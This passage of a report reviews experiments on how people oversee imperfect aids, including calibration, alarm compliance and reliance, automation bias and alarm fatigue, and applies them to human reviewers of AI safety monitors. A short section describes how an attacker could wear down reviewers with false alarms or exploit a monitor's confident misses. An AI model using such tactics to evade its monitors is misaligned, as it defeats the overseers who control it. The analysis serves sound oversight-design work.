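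Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants judged whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and could then change their answer. The suggestions were right 70% of the time in every group, while people working alone were right 65% of the time. Only the stated confidence differed between groups, averaging 70% for the calibrated AI, 80% for the overconfident one and 60% for the underconfident one.

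Each participant practised on ten photos, answered questions about the aid and then judged 30 more photos without learning the right answers. In the second experiment, participants first read whether their aid was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and they learned the right answers during practice.

Li and colleagues call it misuse when someone switches to the aid's wrong suggestion, and disuse when someone doesn't switch to a correct one. Their disuse rates look very high because they include photos where the participant had already picked the right city. The last two columns below, which count changed answers per 30 photos, avoid this problem. They are calculated from the published averages, assuming that people only ever changed to the aid's suggestion.

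| Experiment and aid | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy (points) | Wrong answers put right | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, calibrated | 28% | 73% | 11.9 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 1, overconfident | 41% | 73% | 7.2 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| 1, underconfident | 30% | 83% | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2, calibrated | 29% | 73% | 12.5 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| 2, overconfident | 32% | 80% | 8.0 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 2, underconfident | 32% | 80% | 7.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

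In the first experiment, people with the overconfident aid corrected as many mistakes as people with the calibrated one, but they also gave up more right answers. People with the underconfident aid changed fewer answers, both right and wrong. With either miscalibrated aid, people gained around five points less accuracy than they could have.

The warning and feedback in the second experiment cut the number of right answers that people gave up to follow the overconfident aid from 3.5 to 1.7. But people also corrected fewer wrong answers, and their gain in accuracy did not change significantly. Their trust in the aid's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were just as accurate as before. The warning seems to have led them to distrust the aid altogether, when they only needed to subtract ten points from its stated confidence. An overseer who hears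 only that a monitor is overconfident may likewise start to dismiss correct flags. People received the warning and feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Few people noticed the miscalibration on their own. In the first experiment, 26% recognised the overconfident aid as overconfident, and 29% recognised the underconfident aid as underconfident. Guessing among the three possible answers would have given 33%. These low rates are unsurprising because ten photos are too few to tell an aid that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, even for someone who knows all the answers. More surprisingly, in the second experiment, about a quarter of people with a miscalibrated aid still described it wrongly after reading the correct description.

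The miscalibration in these experiments was also mild, at ten points. The monitors in Biswas's study made far larger errors, giving every missed attack a score below 0.03.

An aid's stated confidence can also affect how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's. This made self-assessment worse for people who were overconfident, but less so than the AI. A reviewer's certainty is therefore not an independent check on a monitor if the reviewer has seen its score.

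### Learning to correct an aid's confidence

People can learn to correct for an overconfident aid if they find out quickly whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. Participants each judged whether 50 such claims were correct, and learned the answer immediately after each judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. Half the claims counted as correct.

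| Aid | Accuracy in first 10 judgements | Accuracy in last 10 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more often right when less confident) | 42% | 69% |

At first, people with the overconfident aid accepted 62% of its wrong claims. By the end they accepted 19%.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. A person who sees confidence c believes that the claim is right with probability v:

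log-odds of v = b + w × log-odds of c

Here b is the person's general trust in the aid and w is how strongly the person responds to its confidence. After each answer, both values shift in proportion to the person's error. The average starting values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so a claim made with 88% confidence produced a belief of about 88%. If that claim is wrong and the person learns at a rate of 0.18 (an illustrative value), b falls to 0.44 and w to 0.37, and the next claim made with 88% confidence produces a belief of 77%.

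This resembles temperature scaling, which uses labelled data, and people need labels just as much. Participants saw about 25 wrong claims in a session that typically lasted nine minutes. If 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, an overseer would have to learn the outcomes of about 250,000 actions to see 25 harmful ones.

The reversed aid was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people failed to reach 60% accuracy over the last 20 judgements, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed had mostly stopped using the confidence and had not learned to read it backwards. A monitor can behave like the reversed aid under a new attack. ProtectAI-v2, for example, tended to score hijacking attacks lower than harmless documents. A reviewer who has learned to trust such a monitor's ranking would have to discover that it had reversed for only one kind of case, which is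 harder than any task Li and Steyvers set.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Many overseers see only whether a case is above or below a threshold, a situation covered by research on alarms. This research distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means staying passive while the alarm is silent. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) attributes the distinction to work by Meyer in the early 2000s. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because they lower the share of alarms that are true, while misses should mainly reduce reliance, because they lower the share of silent cases that are safe.

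In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots keep a cursor on a target with a joystick, as a stand-in for flying, while an imperfect alert warned them of aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses among 80 aircraft. In another, with a lower threshold, it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The pilots complied less with the second alert, but they steered better and judged conflicts more accurately.

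So many false alarms did so little harm partly because lowering the threshold reduced the share of alarms that were true only from 78% to 72%, while it raised the share of silent cases that were safe from 71% to 82%. The pilots could therefore leave the traffic display alone more often. The tradeoff was favorable because more than half the aircraft were on a collision course. Where harm is rare, lowering a threshold adds far more false alarms for each extra case caught.

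Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, studied how people relied on four alarm systems that were prone to misses. The least reliable system, which was right 68.75% of the time, took up extra attention and hurt people's performance on another task.

Manzey and colleagues varied both shares over a much wider range. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. The system flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The team varied how many containers were faulty so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. Students practised with feedback and then saw the alarm system's actual record.

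In the second half of the experiment, students acted on about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and on almost all of them when 70% or 90% were true. They overrode few silent cases until the share of safe ones dropped to 41%. In that group, two of the ten students treated nearly every silent case as an alarm. False alarms didn't noticeably reduce students' reliance on silence, but this is weaker evidence for two separate effects than it appears, because the groups with the most false alarms also had the highest share of safe silent cases. Manzey and colleagues cite other experiments in which false alarms also reduced reliance.

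If the distinction between compliance (acting on a flag) and reliance (trusting the absence of one) holds, the overseer of a monitor for rare attacks will stop complying with it but keep relying on it, whatever share of attacks it misses. The overseer sees false flags every day but, because attacks are rare, hardly ever sees one that the monitor missed.

### Probability matching

Suppose 30% of alarms are true and an overseer can't investigate them. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the overseer should ignore all the alarms and be right 70% of the time. Many people instead act on about 30% of them, which is called probability matching. They are then right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), because they can't tell which alarms are true. If misses are much worse than false alarms, the overseer should act on every alarm.

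In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students did a demanding task while responding to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of them matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and the rest used an all-or-none strategy.

Manzey and colleagues found much less matching. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, the students' average response rates resembled matching, but individuals differed widely. Of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms and 3 acted on nearly all of them. The other 16 fell in between, responding somewhat more often than matching would predict, for instance to 66% of alarms when 50% were true. The students had seen the alarm system's exact record, which may have made the all-or-none strategy more obvious.

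A company that tracks only its reviewers' average response rate could therefore think a team is being selective when half its members ignore every flag. Matching would also be disastrous with a monitor whose flags are true 2% of the time, the figure estimated earlier for Claude Code under an assumed base rate. A reviewer who acted on a random 2% of those flags would let through 98% of the attacks the monitor caught.

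### When people can check an alarm

People responded very differently to alarms once they could check them. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students inspect a container before deciding. An inspection took about eight seconds and always showed whether the alarm was true. Students now checked most alarms, even when only 10% were true, and almost nobody ignored them. The group with 10% true alarms made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 87% in the group with 90% true alarms, who often acted without checking.

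The pay scheme weighted both kinds of error equally, yet students accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm but did extra checking to avoid a 10% risk of a miss. The extra checking reduced the number of supply orders they completed. Students in the three groups with the most false alarms completed about 61, compared with 75 in the first experiment, where they couldn't check.

A third experiment nearly doubled the time per check, to about 14 seconds, but this changed little. Only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. In a fourth experiment, which added another task, workload did affect how people responded.

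This suggests that overseers should show reviewers the evidence behind a flag and make it quick to read. But even the 14-second check is about 20 times faster than the pace Erbacher gives for security analysts, which is twelve alerts an hour, or five minutes each. The experiments don't show whether people would keep checking if each alarm took that long and the evidence were ambiguous.

### Alarms with more than two levels

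A likelihood alarm is a simple way to show an overseer a safety score. It indicates how probable the danger is, for example with a red light for "probable" and an amber one for "possible". Wickens and Colcombe describe an early test of these alarms by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz in 1988. Likelihood alarms improved responses to the alarms when a second task was hard, but didn't improve performance on the second task. The test had only four participants.

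A later experiment with 60 people, also in a simulated chemical plant, gave clearer results. One alarm system showed red for every suspect container. The other raised the same number of alerts per 100 containers but split them into 16 red alarms, 88% of which were true, and 52 less certain amber warnings.

| | Red only | Red in the graded system | Amber in the graded system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to check: acted on | 67% | 99% | 31% |
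| Able to check: acted on without checking | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Able to check: checked first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People with the graded system made fewer wrong decisions when they couldn't check, but both groups made equally few when they could. In both situations, people with the graded system completed more supply orders because they spent less time on alerts.

Wickens and Colcombe had tried three levels with their pilots and found no benefit over two. But their top-level alert was hardly more reliable than the ordinary one, so pilots had little reason to treat it as more certain. In the first experiment, the top-level alert was right 81% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary alert. In the second, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 72%.

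A graded display is therefore only as useful as its scores. In the chemical plant, trusting the red alarms saved time because they were usually right. An overconfident monitor would put red labels on some harmless commands, and would give neither a red nor an amber label to harmful commands it was confident were safe.

### Frequent faults and no attacker

All these experiments needed enough faults to measure how people respond, so faults were common. The aid was wrong on 30% of the photos and half of the dot claims. In the chemical plant experiment, about 5% of containers were faulty even in the condition where faults were rarest. Someone who sees a fault every few minutes stays alert to faults, so we can learn little from these results about a reviewer who may wait months for a real attack. The stakes were also small. Li and Steyvers paid one cent per correct answer, up to 50 cents, and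 most participants in the alarm studies were students who worked for about an hour and had no reputation to protect.

Nobody in these experiments was trying to fool the participants. Someone who learned to reject the overconfident dot-counting aid below 75% confidence did well because its errors kept following the same pattern. An attacker who knew that rule could look for errors the aid makes at confidence above 75%. An attacker could also send harmless cases that set off alarms, wait for compliance with the alarms to fall, and then send the real attack. The experiments on false alarms suggest that this could work, but none of them tested it.

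### Language models as overseers

An overseer can also be a language model that reviews another model's work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, tested whether the way the work is presented affects such an overseer's decisions. Five models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. In one task, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or failed exactly one. When it failed one, the overseer was always shown a customer review that revealed the failure.

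The team varied whether each customer review named its restaurant. They also varied the trace, a written account of how the assistant had supposedly reached its recommendation. Every model judged every task with no trace, with a four-step summary, with a detailed walk through each requirement, and with an even more elaborate version. For bad recommendations, this last version also included a claim that the assistant had re-examined the requirement that the recommendation failed.

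When the reviews didn't name their restaurants, showing overseers a detailed trace instead of none reduced misses from 1.4% to 0% and raised false alarms, where they rejected a good recommendation, from 39% to 60%. That is about 4 fewer misses in 285 judgements and about 60 more false alarms in the same number. Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the detailed trace lowered the overseers' threshold for rejecting work without changing their ability to recognise errors. The shift towards rejection is clear, but the overseers caught nearly every error under all conditions, so it is harder to tell whether their ability also changed.

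In their reasons for these false alarms, the overseers often complained that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding the restaurant's name to each review removed that complaint and many of the false alarms, but a longer trace still increased them in three of the models:

| Share of good recommendations rejected | Unnamed reviews, no trace | Unnamed reviews, most elaborate trace | Named reviews, no trace | Named reviews, most elaborate trace |
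|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed much less. With unnamed reviews, the false-alarm rate rose from 22% to 30% for Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Opus 4.7, but neither rise was clearly more than chance.

Stated confidence was little help in spotting the mistakes of Qwen3-Next, the worst overseer. Its confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was almost 16 points lower for wrong rejections than for correct acceptances, so escalating its less confident rejections could have caught some of the wrong ones.

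People may react to extra detail in the opposite way. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 people more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The language models used as judges in Advani's tests also tended to take a long series of actions as a sign that an agent had finished its task. A likely reason Chen, Zheng and colleagues found otherwise is that they always showed the overseer the evidence of an error, which an attacker would try to hide.

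Half the recommendations in the experiment were bad. At that rate, according to Chen, Zheng and colleagues, the detailed trace is worth including only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% of recommendations were bad and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as bad. The team advises companies to measure how often an overseer rejects work known to be good, because one can't tell from overall accuracy whether an overseer has become less able or only more suspicious.

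## Experiments on whether people notice a failing aid

The aids in the photo and dot experiments made errors at a constant rate throughout. But a monitor can get much worse during use, when attackers find a method it doesn't recognise, and the person reading its scores then has to notice the change.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, makes a failing aid harder to notice. It leads to errors of commission, which are actions taken on wrong advice, such as blocking a harmless command because the monitor scored it 0.97. It also leads to errors of omission, which are failures to act because no advice came, such as approving a harmful command because the monitor didn't flag it. In alarm research terms, commission errors come from too much compliance and omission errors from too much reliance.

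### A heart-sound aid that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI aid. They were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced doctors. The researchers told them that the aid had been right 96% of the time in validation, correctly identifying 97% of abnormal sounds and 89% of normal ones.

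In fact the team had edited the aid's suggestions so that they got worse over four blocks of ten recordings. Half the recordings in each block were abnormal. As an illustration, the last column of the table gives the expected number of disagreements with the aid for a person who is right 75% of the time without it and whose mistakes are independent of the aid's.

| Block | Aid's accuracy | Normal sounds called abnormal | Abnormal sounds called normal | Expected disagreements in ten |
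|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

Each sound came with an animation of its waveform and frequencies. In block 4, the team paired the sounds with animations of other recordings as an extra sign that something had broken.

Participants' average accuracy with the aid fell from 81% in block 1 to 58% in block 4. Half the participants also gave an answer before they saw the aid's suggestion. The accuracy of these unaided answers didn't change significantly, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the fall. From block 2 onwards, aided answers were more accurate than the aid's suggestions but less accurate than unaided answers.

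There were only two possible answers, and the aid's was always wrong in block 4, so people made a mistake there only when they agreed with it. They did so 42% of the time. In block 1, by contrast, they scored 81% because they overrode some good advice. Accepting every suggestion would have given them 90%. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: doing better than the aid alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants missed the first standard in block 1 and the second in the other three blocks.

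Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) said without being asked that the aid had become less reliable. When the team asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. The first drop in reliability was easy to miss, because a rise from three disagreements in ten to four or five can easily look like chance. By block 4, though, a typical participant would have disagreed with the aid on most recordings.

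The experiment never showed participants the right answers, so someone who kept disagreeing with the aid had to decide whether they or the aid was failing. Many seem to have doubted themselves. By block 3, participants who first answered without help were significantly less confident in those answers, although the answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the aid did not drop significantly until block 4. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to question their own judgement before the aid's.

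All participants went through the blocks in the same order, and block 4 combined the worst advice with the mismatched pictures, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The aid also failed faster and more completely than most real aids do. People would probably find it harder to notice a monitor that starts missing one kind of attack while handling everything else well. But these participants had no training in overseeing an AI system, and people with that training might do better.

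### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly wrong advice can sway specialists. They had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

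| Radiologists | Number | Average experience | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from the journal publisher's announcement, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The years of experience come from a trade report, *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

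Inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones, but the experiment can't show how much of that gap was harm, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. If this group would have been right half the time alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 points and right ones raised it by the other 30. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that errors were also far more common in the experiment than they are in clinical use. In addition, no patient's care depended on the readings.

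The first ten suggestions were all correct, which Sánchez says was meant to make the system credible. A perfect run of ten is fairly weak evidence of quality, since an aid that is wrong 20% of the time has an 11% chance of producing one. After that, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Every radiologist saw the accurate start, so the experiment can't show how much it affected the results. Measuring that would take a second group that saw a mistake early on. The average time spent on each mammogram fell over the session, which could reflect growing reliance on the suggestions or just practice at the task.

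A reviewer of a monitor's flags is in a similar position when a new attack appears, because the monitor's good record is based on older attacks.

Experience gave some protection. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found the same pattern in brain scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. But both studies had very few experienced readers, and experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment.

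### When the aid stays silent

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested errors of omission with a real product. Ten breast screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with an AI system that marked suspicious regions. The set included 14 cancers the AI had failed to mark and 14 healthy cases it had wrongly marked.

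On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they recognised) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A typical reader recognised ten of the 14 alone and, six weeks later, only five or six with the AI.

Readers did better on the healthy cases with wrong marks, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21% without AI. So in both groups of cases, readers called more mammograms normal in the second round. The missing marks may have reassured them about the cancers, and they may have looked at the wrong marks and dismissed them. Alternatively, they may have become less inclined to raise concerns on a second reading. The experiment can't rule this out because everyone read without AI first.

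If silence is the cause, this is a problem for overseers who rely on a human reviewer to catch the monitor's confident misses. A reviewer who sees that the monitor scored a command near 0 may do worse than one who sees no score.

### Judging first

One proposed remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the aid's. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion.

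*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and then chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs. They either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

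These are the results for picking the ingredient. The last row is calculated from the published averages.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right on questions where the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right on questions where the AI was right | about 72% | about 67% | about 40% |

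Forcing clearly helped people resist wrong suggestions, though they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. It did not improve overall accuracy, perhaps because people also followed less of the good advice (last row), which was three times as common as the bad. If these effects held at other error rates, forcing would raise overall accuracy only with an aid that was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. An overseer might still want forcing with a more accurate aid if following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

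Schlicker and colleagues tested the effect of judging first on its own. The 24 participants who answered before seeing the suggestion did no better overall than the 24 who saw it first. In block 4, where all the advice was wrong, those who answered first were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for the other group. The 95% interval for that gap, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is roughly −2 to 27 points. This is only weak evidence that judging first lowers accuracy, but it makes a large benefit in that block unlikely.

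Forcing made no difference to overall accuracy in either experiment. The results conflict only on how forcing affected people's resistance to wrong advice, and several features of the experiments could explain that conflict.

- **What the team tested.** Buçinca and colleagues pooled three designs. They found no significant differences between the three, but they don't give a separate result for judging first.
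- **How easy the errors were to see.** The meal AI went wrong by failing to recognise an ingredient that was visible in the photo, so anyone who looked properly could catch it. A heart murmur is much harder to verify. The physicians could replay the sound, but they rated their own skill at only 3 out of 5, and someone who is unsure the first time may be just as unsure the second.
- **How hard people were already working.** Online workers earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes. When the suggestion appeared at once, most of them took it, and forcing made them look at the photo. The physicians were volunteers who listened to each recording in either group, so judging first may have added little.
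- **What people believed about the aid.** Schlicker's participants had read that it was 96% accurate. A physician who disagreed with it had a reason to give way, even after writing down a correct answer.

The second and fourth points suggest that judging first works when people can check the evidence and have no strong reason to defer. Neither experiment varied these conditions, so this remains a guess. Reviewers of coding agents could sometimes check the evidence, for example when a command plainly deletes files the user never mentioned, but not when a hijacking instruction is buried in a long document.

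People also disliked designs that forced them to think. In the meal experiment, they trusted and preferred the AI least in the designs where they made the best decisions when it was wrong. Forcing people to think helped most among those who said they enjoy demanding mental work. A company that made reviewers use such designs all day could expect some of them to look for ways around them.

### Ignoring good advice

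People can also underuse an aid. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies, calls rejecting an algorithm's information "algorithmic aversion" and treats it as the opposite of automation bias.

Sánchez reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complicated written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians who could use GPT-4, 74% for those who couldn't, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't measure which.

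*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave an AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated their own accuracy. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. This would be a problem with an overconfident monitor, because reviewers would check least carefully where the scores are most extreme.

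These results show that people underuse good advice, but not that they reject it because it comes from a machine. Testing that requires giving people the same advice under different labels. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, randomly labelled as coming from a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was three points too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was three points too lenient. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out.

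| Proposed mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when the marks were labelled as coming from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, their marks were 0.3 points, or 22%, further from the fair mark. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks. The experiment therefore found extra deference to the AI on harsh marks, but no aversion to it.

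The label mattered less than the proposed mark. Even when a harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's, teachers ended up 1.4 points from the fair one, nearly half the original error. Sánchez describes a similar result from Gaube and colleagues, who gave physicians the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Much of what looks like automation bias may be a general readiness to accept advice from any source.

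Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent. But teachers in the same study rated the AI's ability below a colleague's whether the mark was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so they may partly have been justifying the marks they had given.

If the finding carried over to monitors, a reviewer would be slower to overturn an unjustified block by a machine than one by a colleague, but would treat an unjustified approval the same way from either. However, marking an exercise is very different from reviewing commands, and each teacher made only one decision.

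### Article 14 and awareness

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. It also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, especially when a system gives information or recommendations for people's decisions.

The duty does not apply yet. According to Sánchez, an amendment of July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, listed in the Act's Annex III, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, including most medical devices that use AI, the obligations now start on 2 August 2028. The first date applies to systems that mark students' work, and the second to aids like those for heart sounds and mammograms. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because a monitor checks its commands, so many of the overseers this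 report discusses would fall outside Article 14.

None of these experiments shows that awareness of automation bias improves people's decisions. The closest test is a trial by Qazi and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. All of them received suggestions from a language model, but for half of them, the suggestions contained serious planted errors in three of six cases. That half reasoned less accurately. Training therefore didn't fully protect them. It may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

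The other evidence is even weaker. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a web article on the marking experiment, lists two relevant studies. In a preprint by Puppart and Aru, a short lesson on AI didn't reduce over-reliance. In a study by Beck and colleagues, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, but sceptics may differ from other people in many ways, so this doesn't show that making people sceptical would help. In the marking experiment, teachers' extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among those who felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. In the photo experiment, a warning and feedback didn't significantly change how much an overconfident aid helped people.

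Knowing about automation bias also doesn't enable an overseer to tell whether the aid is failing today. Under Article 14, overseers should also be able to monitor a system's operation and detect anomalies, and most of Schlicker's participants fell short of this. The team suggests that hospitals and developers are better placed than a single physician to detect a malfunction because they can track a system across many patients.

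Judging first could help people notice a failing aid even if it doesn't improve individual decisions, because it leaves a record of how often they disagree with the aid. Suppose 24 reviewers each judge ten different cases and are right 75% of the time. When the aid's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, each reviewer's disagreements rise from about 3 to 4.5, which is hard to notice. Across all 240 cases, disagreements rise from about 72 to 108, far more than chance would explain.

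Pooling disagreements works in this example because half of the cases are abnormal and the aid errs often. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that suddenly missed every harmful action would change the disagreement rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Pooled disagreements could then reveal a surge in false alarms, but not a new kind of miss.

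## Hospital evidence on alarm fatigue

In 2010, a patient at an American medical centre had a cardiac arrest after repeated alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death. Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. Hospital staff work with such alarms for years, so studies of their work can detect effects that an hour-long experiment with students can't.

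### How many alarms are false

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) describe the 2010 case in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. They also recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed.

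Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms. They examined all seven leads of the electrocardiogram, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles, and checked blood pressure and oxygen readings when needed. When pairs rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%. Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false.

| Alarm | Alarms judged | False |
|---|---|---|
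| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a milder disturbance) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient produced 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%, but the share of false alarms was high even without that patient. If all 5,725 were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still have been false.

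A true alarm may also need no action. After excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Only 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. To measure how much of reviewers' time a monitor wastes, an overseer should therefore count the flags that led to action as well as the correct flags.

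Many of the false alarms occurred because the software did not use information the monitor already had. In 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms, a heartbeat was visible in at least one lead. The patient with 5,725 alarms had weak signals in six leads and an adequate one in the seventh. Settings were another cause. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135, but nobody raised the alarm limit from 130. The resulting alarms, along with repeated alarms for an irregular rhythm that staff already knew about, came to 211 an hour for six days. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting on. Poor signal quality, which the team had expected to matter more, affected only 9% of the false alarms.

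The team judged only alarms that the monitors raised, so the study gives no miss rate.

Alarms are also frequent outside adult intensive care. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. The two larger departments averaged one every 30 seconds. About 86% were technical alarms, which usually meant a sensor had come loose or lost its signal. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). Neither team checked which alarms were false, but staff can seldom do much about an alarm that stops within seconds.

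### Response times after many needless alarms

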